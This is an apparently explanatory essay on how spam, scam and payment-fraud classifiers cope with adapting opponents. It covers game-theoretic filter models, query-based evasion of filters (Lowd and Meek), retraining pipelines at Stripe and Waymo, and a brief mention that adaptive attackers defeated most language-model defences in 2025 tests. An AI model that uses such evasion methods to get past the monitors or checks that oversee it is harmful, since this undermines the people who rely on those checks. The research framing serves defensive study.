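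Google moved the analysis to a larger Gemini model on its servers in October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Google Chrome* explains that the earlier version protected only people whose devices could run the model. The larger model identifies a page's purpose and the brand it claims to represent, and estimates how likely the page is to be a scam. It analyzes the text only when a site already shows strong signs of a scam, according to ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026), and Safe Browsing still considers the model's output together with the site's reputation.

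*How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) said that Enhanced Protection made users twice as safe as the standard mode. By October 2026 Google's figure was ten times as safe. Both figures cover the whole mode, and several features changed in between, so they can't show how much Gemini contributed. One of the newer features is a milder warning for pages that are suspicious but not certainly dangerous. A false alarm does less harm when the warning is milder, so Google can show it at a lower level of confidence.

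Scammers found a way around Chrome's checks on downloads. In a trick called ClickFix, they use a web page to tell users that something is wrong with their computer and persuade them to copy a command and run it outside the browser. Chrome now checks copied text for such commands (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*).

### Where do mail services use language models?

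For most of this contest, mail services coped by giving their filters better features, using evidence about senders and retraining. Language models that interpret messages came late, and the largest services seem to use them as one source of evidence among several.

Wen announced in December 2024 that Gmail had a new language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, which blocked 20% more spam than before. It also processed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, so it may have helped partly by processing reports quickly. A second model used hundreds of signals about risky messages to select which protections to apply. Neither model necessarily reasons about each message, since developers can train a language model to output a score like any other classifier.

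Cloudflare, which filters mail for businesses, uses language models to find new wording in malicious messages. It then updates a smaller, specialized model, which does the blocking because it is faster. This resembles Waymo's use of teacher and student models. Cisco uses a language model on live mail, but only on messages that its other detectors classify with moderate confidence.

These designs save computation, and the other evidence can also help a model classify mail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two language models on a collection of real emails and synthetic variants. Both models recognized phishing well without any special training, but the results depended on whether they received information about a message besides its text. They also struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail. That boundary depends partly on the reader, so Graham's personal filters had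 an advantage because they learned from what each user deleted.

SC Media's *Email security, AI benefits/risks* describes some newer products in which a language model coordinates the whole analysis, and argues that traditional filters are almost unable to detect attacks they have never seen. The article reads like a vendor's pitch, and RETVec is a counterexample to its broadest claim, but personalized attacks lend the argument some support.

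The case for run-time interpretation is stronger when a scam develops over a long conversation. In October 2026 Google announced that Android would use Gemini to warn people about scam messages (Moon, 2026, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*). Some Android phones already used a smaller Gemini model to look for romance scams, in which a criminal spends a long time building a relationship before proposing a fraudulent investment. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that these scams work by gradual manipulation and lack the typical warning signs. A filter that scores each message separately has little chance of catching one, because every message may be harmless on its own.

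## What does game theory say about an opponent who adapts to the classifier?

Mail services mostly learned about new tricks after spammers had used them. Game theory, the study of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does, lets them plan for some tricks in advance. Researchers have used it to work out whether a fixed filter can still catch spam from an opponent who knows how it works.

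### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game with payoffs for both sides. In its experiments, the filter's operator gains 1 for each message sorted correctly and loses 1 for each spam message let through. The operator loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the experiment. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, minus a penalty for any changes made to it, such as 1 for every added word.

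The spammer therefore wants the cheapest change that gets a message past the filter. Take the message from Graham's data with the words "quality", "investment" and "valuable", whose log-odds add up to 5.44. Graham's threshold of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, so the spammer has to lower the total by 3.24. Adding "perl" lowers it by 4.60 and costs only 1. If the spammer knew only mildly innocent words that lowered the total by 0.2 each, the disguise would take 17 words and still be profitable. At 0.15 per word it would take 22 words, which is more than the message is worth, so the spammer would give up. (This ignores Graham's limit of fifteen words.)

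If spammers can only add words, and every added word is equally undesirable to them, they can disguise a message with the fewest additions by starting with the words the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail and stopping once the message passes. If some changes are worse for the spammer than others, finding the least damaging set that works is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But a close approximation is quick to compute, so this difficulty gives the filter little protection.

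### A filter that allows for the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues estimated how often each message would occur after spammers had disguised their mail. When a message arrives, their program finds the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one and adds their frequencies to the message's own frequency. The table shows this calculation for an invented sales pitch, with frequencies chosen to match the probabilities in Graham's data.

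| | Copies per 100 million spam messages | Copies per 100 million legitimate messages | Chance that a copy is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch alone, before spammers react | 230,000 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Pitch with "perl", before spammers react | 23 | 10 | 70% |
| Pitch alone, after spammers react | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Pitch with "perl", after spammers react | 230,023 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The new filter blocks the disguised pitch but delivers the original, without "perl", because a spammer who behaves as predicted never sends it. This reduces false positives, but a spammer who sent the original anyway would get through.

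Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary. These are the results with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, so the filter should block any message at least 85% likely to be spam.

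| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | None | 94 | 2 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words completely defeated the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter caught about as much spam as the plain one had before the spammer reacted. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter, probably because it removes evidence that adding words leaves in place.

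The comparison favours the defence, because the adversary-aware filter was given the spammer's exact costs and options, while the spammer had designed the disguises to beat the plain filter, unaware that a different one would classify them. The experiment shows how much a correct prediction of the opponent helps, but developers would rarely have one this accurate.

Ordinary concept drift did far less damage. To imitate such drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on another collection, in which the legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. Both did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. Methods designed for concept drift allow for inputs that change over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier, as a spammer's do.

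The adversary-aware filter is also an early example of a narrow service that searches as it runs. For each message, it searches through the originals that a spammer might have started from, which took less than 5 milliseconds on average. The developers wrote this search by hand, and it produces only a probability, so it is closer to the explicit search that Hubinger and colleagues recommended than to a learned optimizer.

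### Why the contest went in circles

Dalvi and colleagues then let the two sides keep responding to each other. The adversary-aware filter did better than a plain one in every round, but the contest never stabilized. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

Suppose the filter begins by treating one group of words, such as "syntax" and "phoneme", as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer adds them to every message, so they become common in spam, and the second version of the filter stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer switches to another group, such as "lecture" and "abstract". "Syntax" and "phoneme" then appear almost entirely in legitimate mail again, so the third version counts them in a message's favor, and the spammer goes back to them. Each version learns only from the latest round, so it repeats the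 mistake of the version before last.

A stable outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each possible change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But calculating it requires the exact probability of every message, and in general there are far too many filters to compare. Ten words that can each be present or absent make 1,024 possible messages, and about 10<sup>308</sup> different filters could divide those into spam and legitimate mail.

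### Committing to a filter that the opponent can see

Later models simplified the problem by restricting the kinds of filter and fixing the order of moves. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the developers commit to a filter first, and the spammer then sees it and chooses the best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The developers can predict the spammer's response to any filter, so they choose the filter that does best after that response.

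Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score. Legitimate messages score at most 5, and spam scores at least 8. Lowering a message's score by more than 2 points costs the spammer more than the message is worth. A developer who looked only at past mail might block everything above 6.5, halfway between the two groups, and the spammer would get a message through by lowering its score from 8 to 6. A developer who expected this would set the threshold at 5.5, which would let every legitimate message through and leave the spammer no profitable way past the filter. The threshold could stay there for years if the spammer's costs and options didn't change. But if the spammer could profitably lower scores by 4 points, spam could score as low as 4, and no threshold would separate it from legitimate mail.

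Real filters use many features, and a developer has to solve one optimization problem inside another. Even the simplest version, with only linear formulas, is NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer found an easier case, in which the spammer can shift a message's features by any amount in any direction but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the distance. The spammer's best response is to shift the features in whichever direction changes the score fastest, and a formula gives the distance. Substituting this formula into the developer's problem leaves a single optimization problem, though standard methods may find only a locally best answer. All this work happens during training, so the deployed filter can be an ordinary fixed classifier.

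The order of moves also determines what each side has to know. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker in this model has full information about the filter, and the defender has perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible actions. Assuming that the attacker knows the filter is pessimistic, since mail services don't publish their filters. But it is optimistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs, and a filter designed for the wrong costs may not be safe.

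*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) applies the same order of moves to ordinary people. An institution publishes a rule, and applicants can spend money or effort to change their features if this gets them a better result. Suppose a lender wants to accept people with a credit score of at least 600, and anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming more likely to repay. A threshold of 600 would accept people who started as low as 550. A threshold of 650 would accept exactly the right people if everyone who could benefit from gaming the rule did so. But an applicant who started at 620 would have to game the rule to get a loan, and would be rejected if they were too honest to do so.

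Hardt and his co-authors found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules for a natural class of cost functions. For cost functions in general, they proved that even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard. The spam problem is harder in one respect, because legitimate senders usually don't adjust their messages to suit the filter. Making a filter stricter to catch disguised spam can therefore block their mail too.

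### Choosing at the same time

If neither side can see the other's choice, the game has no leader. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. This matters because if there are several equilibria and each side plays its part of a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly.

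Their conditions require smooth, convex objectives, which many standard learning methods have. The two sides' losses must also curve in the same way, which is a much stricter requirement. The penalty on a complicated filter multiplied by the penalty on altering messages must also exceed a certain value. If the penalty on altering messages halves, developers need to double the penalty on complexity to keep the guarantee. This makes sense because a finely tuned filter depends on details of past mail, which a spammer can easily change when the penalty for doing so is low.

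The model does not assume that spammers want to do as much damage as possible. A spammer wants profit, and some mistakes that hurt the mail service don't help the spammer. Planning for the worst case can therefore produce a filter that is stricter than necessary. However, Brückner and Scheffer warned against relying on the equilibrium if the opponent is irrational, if there are several equilibria, or if the opponent can test the filter before choosing. The last condition holds for most mail services, since anyone can open an account and send messages to it.

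### How much can an opponent learn by testing?

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can't look inside the filter but can send test messages and see which ones arrive. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and wants to find an accepted message as close as possible to the original sales pitch.

They found a simple procedure for filters that add up a weight for each word. The spammer starts with the accepted message and treats every difference from the pitch as a change. The spammer then tries undoing each change and replacing each pair of changes with a single new one, keeping any result that still gets through. When no further improvement is possible, the resulting message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, which would be difficult because even determining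 whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-hard.

Lowd and Meek tried the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets them jointly. The table gives medians for a spammer who knew either a dictionary of 23,000 words or just the 1,000 most common words in the training data.

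| Filter | Words known to the spammer | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which changing words in the message body never affected the result. An opponent who could also edit the subject line would probably have succeeded in many of those runs.

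Sending 25,000 test messages at one per second would take about seven hours. A mail service could make this harder by limiting the number of messages from each sender, or by changing the filter before the spammer has finished. But Lowd and Meek designed their procedure to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could succeed with far fewer tests. They left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained.

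More complicated filters may not be much safer. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if developers can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an opponent who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. The opponent uses the same learning method, with the filter's decisions as labels. Secrecy therefore protects a filter mainly by limiting how many decisions an opponent can see. But the theorem guarantees only that the copy is accurate on average, so it could agree with the filter on nearly all ordinary mail and still be wrong about the unusual messages a spammer wants to send.

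### Choosing between filters at random

A service can make its decisions harder to copy by choosing at random between two filters. Suppose the filters disagree on a fraction Δ of messages, and the service uses the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise. Vorobeychik and Li showed that the best single copy will be wrong about a fraction Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of the decisions. This fraction is largest when the service chooses each filter with equal probability.

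The service becomes less accurate because it sometimes uses the worse filter. If the filters have error rates of 5% and 3% and disagree on 6% of messages, choosing between them with equal probability raises the service's error rate from 3% to 4%, while a copy wrongly predicts 3% of the service's decisions. The service benefits if it considers preventing copying at least a third as important as its own accuracy. Below that point, it should always use the better filter. Intermediate probabilities are never strictly better, because the service's loss of accuracy and the copy's error rate both rise in proportion to *p* until *p* reaches one half.

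Vorobeychik and Li found a similar pattern when they modelled the attacks themselves. The best policy was to randomize evenly between the filters against highly targeted attacks, and usually to use only the better filter against indiscriminate ones. In experiments on the Enron email collection, randomizing made filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters received more training data, because two accurate filters make mostly the same decisions and switching between them hides very little.

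*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, gives a stronger reason to randomize. In their game, both sides can adapt fully, and the attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected. They found that at equilibrium the defender has to randomize, choosing only among rules that flag attacks above some level of reward.

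For example, suppose a fraudster can charge up to $1,200 to a stolen card, keeps the money either way, and loses $1,000 in future earnings if the bank flags the charge. If the bank always flags charges of $500 or more, the fraudster will charge $499. The bank will then want to lower the limit, and the fraudster will charge just under the new one. Instead, the bank could pick a limit at random between $200 and $1,200 for each charge. It would then flag a $300 charge 10% of the time and a $700 charge 50% of the time, and the fraudster would make $200 on average from either. Every other amount in this range would also make $200 on average, so the fraudster would gain nothing by knowing how the bank chose its limits.

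Randomizing the threshold addresses the problem that made Dalvi and colleagues' contest cycle, where each fixed filter gave the spammer a specific weakness to exploit. It also requires no reasoning about the individual case. A service can store a list of thresholds and their probabilities, draw a random number to select one, and leave its weights unchanged. But two identical charges may get different treatment, which makes the service harder to test and its decisions harder to justify to customers.

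### When is a fixed classifier enough?

A fixed classifier can be enough when developers know which changes an opponent can make, and the changes needed to make a bad input look like a good one would leave the opponent worse off. Gmail's RETVec benefits from similar conditions, because misspelled words have to stay readable.

Developers don't need to know the opponent's costs exactly. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) criticized earlier models for assuming that each side knows the other's costs and beliefs. Their filter treats the opponent's choice as uncertain and weights each possible disguise by its probability. In the sales-pitch example, suppose the chance that a spammer would disguise the pitch with "perl" is only 1 in 1,000. About 253 copies of the disguised pitch would then appear in spam for every 10 in legitimate mail, so a message containing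 it would be 96% likely to be spam. The undisguised pitch would still look like spam, so the spammer couldn't get past the filter by leaving out the disguise.

But Naveiro and colleagues still assume that the classifier can work out every attack possible on a given message. A model that includes only added words doesn't cover a spammer who puts the pitch in a picture. In the example with suspicion scores, doing this could lower a message's score from 8 to 0 with very little effort. The threshold of 5.5 would then be useless, even though it was calculated correctly for the changes in the model.

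Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that models often measure how much a disguise hurts the spammer by how far it moves the message's features. Replacing a word with a synonym then counts as removing one word and adding another, although the spammer may lose nothing by it. Li and Vorobeychik developed a model that allows for such substitutions, and report that their filters also hold up when the real opponent differs from the one assumed. That is useful if developers have misjudged how much a known trick hurts the spammer, but it is weaker evidence that the filters would withstand kinds of tricks the developers never considered.

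More recent work hasn't removed this limit. Leader-follower games are often NP-hard, so *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) concerns a special case in which both sides measure their losses by squared error. Faster algorithms help developers find the best filter for a given list of changes, but they don't make the list complete. In 2025 tests, attackers who adapted to each defence defeated most language-model defences that had been tuned to fixed sets of attacks.

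Any fixed classifier is therefore only a temporary solution against an opponent who can invent new kinds of change, however carefully its developers have planned. When the opponent uses a trick that their model doesn't cover, the developers can add it and release a new version, or they can give the service some way to interpret unfamiliar messages as they arrive.

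## Can retraining take the place of adaptation inside the model?

A service whose model doesn't adapt as it runs can still respond to a new trick if a retraining pipeline replaces the model quickly enough. Payment fraud is a hard test of this, because fraudsters react to the model and payment firms have been retraining against them for years.

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and screens them with a service called Radar. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar looks at more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and takes less than a tenth of a second to allow it, block it or send it for further checks. About 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

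### From a disputed charge to a new version

Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, from Radar's early years, describes how Stripe might train a new version on 31 December. With the later stages filled in from other accounts, the pipeline runs like this:

1. **Collect.** The firm stores every payment with its features, such as whether the card and the internet address come from the same country and how often the card was declined in the past day.
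2. **Label.** A payment counts as fraud if the cardholder disputes it. This can take two months, so the firm uses only payments made before the end of October.
3. **Detect drift.** Monitoring software looks for changes in the inputs or a rise in errors.
4. **Train.** The new model learns from the payments of January to September.
5. **Test.** The firm tries the model on October's payments, which played no part in training. It may then run the model in "shadow", where it scores live payments but the old model still makes the decisions.
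6. **Release.** The new model takes over, with its weights fixed.
7. **Roll back.** If the new version does badly, the firm restores the old one.

The newest payment in the training data is three months old on the day of release.

*ChequeMark* (2026) proposes a system, not yet in use, for detecting fraud in business deposits, and shows how a bank might organize retraining. Monitoring software would raise an alert if the model's average performance over 30 days fell more than 5% below its baseline, or if important features shifted significantly. Staff would have to approve each retraining. A registry would record every version's training date, settings, test results and status, and the logs would show which version produced each score.

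Deciding when to retrain is hard because a model's inputs can shift without making its performance worse. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared an early training period with four later ones in a public collection of card transactions. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, yet a classifier trained on the early labels did not get significantly worse in any later period. An alarm based only on input shifts would have triggered retraining in all four.

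An alarm can instead track the model's error rate, but fraud is so rare that this rate fluctuates by chance. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested one such alarm on the same collection with a limited number of retrainings. In 51 of 54 configurations, false alarms used up all the retrainings before drift was supposed to begin. On artificial data with a sudden change, retraining on a schedule gave 70% accuracy after the change, compared with 61% to 62% for two kinds of alarm. Alarms did slightly better only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could have been chance.

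### Late labels and missing labels

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that labels for honest payments mostly arrive last. A dispute shows that a payment was fraudulent, but the lack of one proves little until the dispute period ends. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. Software can estimate a model's accuracy sooner from the model's own confidence, but the firm needs these estimates most when the right answers have changed, and they tend to be too optimistic then.

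*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a partial remedy, which is to train one model on the labels that investigators produce quickly and a second on the labels that take longer to arrive.

Other labels never arrive, because nobody finds out whether a payment that Radar blocked was fraudulent. Manapat recounts that when Stripe retrained its model a year later, with the same features and the same method, the new version was much worse. The main cause was that the old model had kept the fraud it recognized out of the new model's training data. He thought that fraudsters had also adapted, but that this couldn't explain such a large drop.

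In his invented example, Stripe receives a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 payments prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the random sample, the only frauds in the next training set would be the 10,000 that the model missed, and the next model would have no examples of the obvious ones.

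Stripe gave each sampled payment a weight of 20 in training. To collect the sample, the firm knowingly lets through 4,000 frauds. Manapat recommended letting through more payments with scores just above the limit and almost none with scores near 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. But a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments in training, so a single wrong label there could do a lot of harm.

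Missing labels are in one way worse than late ones. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains, a delay unrelated to the model or the label only makes the firm's information out of date. When the model's decisions determine which labels the firm sees, that information is biased, and waiting longer doesn't correct the bias.

### How quickly do fraud models go stale?

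The measurements vary a great deal. Ozechi also tested an Isolation Forest, which uses no labels and flags payments that are easy to separate from the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first later period to 0.20 in the fourth. Little of this fall came from the model's age, since a version trained on the third period also scored lower on the fourth period (0.22) than on the first (0.30). Most of it came from the later fraud being harder to detect or rarer.

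*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used a sample of 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent, collected over nine weeks from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Periodic retraining raised a standard classifier's F1 score by 4.2 percentage points compared with leaving it unchanged.

Some models barely decay without retraining. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) compared a risk-assessment model trained once with one retrained before each of five tests. Both averaged an F1 of 0.87, though the model trained once slipped slightly in the last two tests. Malware detectors can decay much faster. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malicious files in some weeks of October, while detectors trained in September caught over 95%.

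### Attacks that end before the next release

Retraining can help against an attack only if the new version arrives before the attack ends. If an attack continues at a steady rate for *L* days and a new version takes *d* days to appear, the old model handles a fraction *d*/*L* of the attack, or all of it if *d* is larger than *L*.

| Length of attack | New version after 2 hours | New version after 2 days | New version after 60 days |
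|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 days | 0.8% | 20% | 100% |
| 100 days | 0.1% | 2% | 60% |

The delay runs from the start of the attack, so it includes the wait for labels. Stripe says it cut Radar's training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, and Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports that the company had earlier begun training new models every night. Neither change shortens the weeks cardholders take to notice a fraudulent charge. Fast training mainly helps engineers try more ideas and respond to attacks that investigators label quickly.

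A slow pipeline can also miss scheduled retrainings. In Dasari's simulations, a retraining could not start until the previous one had finished. When each took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, the pipeline skipped every other retraining.

If an attack lasts ten minutes, as the typical scam site does, daily retraining helps only through features that the attack shares with earlier attacks. The values of some of these features change by the minute, even though the model's weights do not. For example, suppose a model has learned to treat many recent declines on a card as suspicious. If thieves began testing a card five minutes ago, the model will respond using the same rule as before, because the firm has updated the card's count of declines.

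Payment firms have put a lot of effort into such shared features. In 2025 Stripe announced a "foundation model" trained on tens of billions of payments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, it turns each payment into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models can use. Stripe claims that the model raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% almost overnight. If that is a relative increase, the earlier models caught at most 61% of these attacks.

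In 2026 Stripe extended Radar to all the payment methods it supports. Bakouch writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that when Radar blocks a stolen card at one business, it flags the same device and internet address for bank transfers and digital wallets across Stripe's network. He also claims that models customized to a single business catch at least 15% more fraud for early users without increasing false positives. These claims come from the company selling the product, which hasn't published the tests behind them.

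In the Coinbase data, retraining and shared features fell short against a new attack. In the eighth week, a coordinated burst of small payments accounted for 206 frauds. Retraining the classifier increased the share it caught by only 9.2 percentage points, because the latest version had been trained before the attack. A language model with frozen weights caught 38.4 points more than the classifier that was never retrained. It had seen no labelled examples of the attack, but it compared each new payment with the user's recent ones. The classifier also had summaries of each user's history, so fresh features alone weren't enough.

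This is the clearest evidence here that adaptation at run time can do something retraining can't. But it comes from one burst at one company, and the language model did 16.4 points worse than the unretrained classifier on the 55 frauds involving the most money. The language model was also slower, averaging 1.4 seconds per payment against under 0.1 seconds for the classifier. Tan and colleagues envisage using it only for payments that a faster system flags as risky or ambiguous.

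### When each new model changes the data

Retraining over months has a further problem because each new fraud model changes what fraudsters do, which changes the data for the next model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining still converges.

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on the data the current model produced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model.

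Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react to a change in the weights, so that changing the weights by a distance *d* shifts the data points by at most ε*d* on average. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

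Suppose a model is a single number, θ, and its loss on a data point *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². Retraining then sets θ to the average of the data, and γ and β are both 1. Suppose also that this average is 10 plus some multiple of the current θ.

| Rule | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ(next) = 10 + 0.5θ | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| θ(next) = 10 − 1.2θ | 0 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.88 |

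In the first row ε is 0.5, and θ approaches 20. In the second row ε is 1.2, because sensitivity measures the size of the reaction, not its direction. A stable value exists at about 4.55, but each retraining overshoots it by 20% more than the last.

Smaller steps would help in the second case. If the firm moved θ only halfway to its new value each time, the sequence would be 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55. But this works only if the data move in the opposite direction to θ. If they move in the same direction, as in θ(next) = 10 + 1.2θ, going halfway only slows the divergence.

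Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory by simulating a lender, using the credit records of 18,357 people. In the simulation, each person could change three of their ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but never converged when they were easy to change.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is easier to meet if part of the data doesn't depend on the model. If that part always makes up at least a fraction α of the data, ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). In the one-number example, an α of 0.4 would raise the limit from 1 to 1.67. This is encouraging for payment firms, since most customers shop the same way whichever fraud model is in use.

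However, the theorem's other assumptions fit fraud badly. Radar is a deep neural network, whose loss isn't convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasizes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the conditions fails. Fraudsters may also react abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data jump from 1 to 0 once θ reaches one half, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much as the simulated spam contest of 2004 went in circles. A fraudster who always charges just under the bank's limit behaves in a similar way.

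The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails if an opponent invents a new trick between deployments, and a model that was stable last year no longer is. Even without new tricks, a stable model needn't be the best one. It does best on the data that its own deployment produces, but deploying a different model might produce data that are easier to classify.

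### Waymo's data cycle

Waymo runs a similar cycle for its taxis. A separate AI system called the Critic reviews the millions of miles they drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, and picks out bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Software extracts and labels the relevant data, and Waymo retrains its models and tests them in simulation. The new version must then pass a safety review that includes human judgment. Engineers concentrate on the cases hardest to resolve.

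Waymo has three advantages over a payment firm when it retrains. It usually knows within seconds whether a manoeuvre went wrong, while Stripe may wait two months for a dispute. It can replay a scene in simulation with the new model in control, whereas a bank can't replay a blocked payment to see whether the cardholder would have disputed it. A correct fix should also keep working, because road users aren't trying to defeat it.

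The cycle still depends on the Critic recognizing bad driving. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving system "risks grading its own homework". If the Critic and the driving model shared a blind spot, retraining would not remove it. Releasing a fix also doesn't prove that it works, as the school-bus incidents after Waymo's recall showed.

### Updating after every example

A firm could cut the delay further by letting the deployed model change its weights after each labelled example. Dasari compared this with ordinary retraining in 3,933 simulated runs, using a simple linear model. The table gives average accuracy after the data changed.

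| Data | Fixed, never retrained | Fixed, retrained on a schedule | Updated after every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Full retraining added nothing of practical importance to a model that was already updating itself, even when each retraining took a long time.

The comparison favours continual updating because every correct label arrived immediately after the prediction, whereas labels for loans would take months or years. Dasari also added artificial drift to the two real collections, and a large neural network might react less smoothly to single examples than a linear model does. The results show how much a service loses by waiting to use labels it already has, but they don't show that continual updating would have stopped the burst at Coinbase, where labels took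 about two weeks to arrive.

Continual updating also gives up the main safety advantage of a pipeline, which is that someone has to approve each change. A model that a tester approved in the morning will have changed by the afternoon. A fraudster could make legitimate purchases from a new account and shift the weights with each one.

### Does the pipeline become the system to worry about?

With separate releases, a firm can test each version, compare it with the last and withdraw it, while the model that handles payments stays fixed. Testing matters because even a small increase in the error rate can block many good payments. Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, Radar blocks about one good payment for every fraudulent one, and a version with double the error rate would block about two. A shadow run could reveal this before any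 customer noticed. This arrangement is close to Drexler's idea of treating development as a separate service.

Going back to an earlier version of a model is less useful against an opponent than against a bug, because fraudsters may already know how to beat the earlier version. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. A model trained only on recent data may therefore no longer recognize an old attack and need to be retrained to catch it.

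Tests also share the weaknesses of the training data. Suppose a gang makes thousands of small, legitimate purchases with a particular kind of email address so that the next model learns to trust it. Some of these purchases will be among the payments set aside for testing, so trusting the address will look correct. A good test score wouldn't reveal the problem, so the firm would have to examine where its data came from.

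Some of what people learn about one version of a model also doesn't apply to the next. Ozechi tested how well explanations of which features led the original detector to flag a payment described the decisions of retrained detectors. The old explanations still had some value, but were consistently less accurate than new ones. An auditor who understood one version would therefore have to redo part of the work after every release, which is difficult if releases are nightly.

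The pipeline as a whole adapts to opponents, even if each model is fixed. It stores data on past attacks, searches through possible models and selects those that score well on an objective. This is of little concern in an ordinary pipeline, because engineers wrote the objective and the search can only produce models that output a fraud score. The concern grows when a language model replaces the engineers in deciding what to try next.

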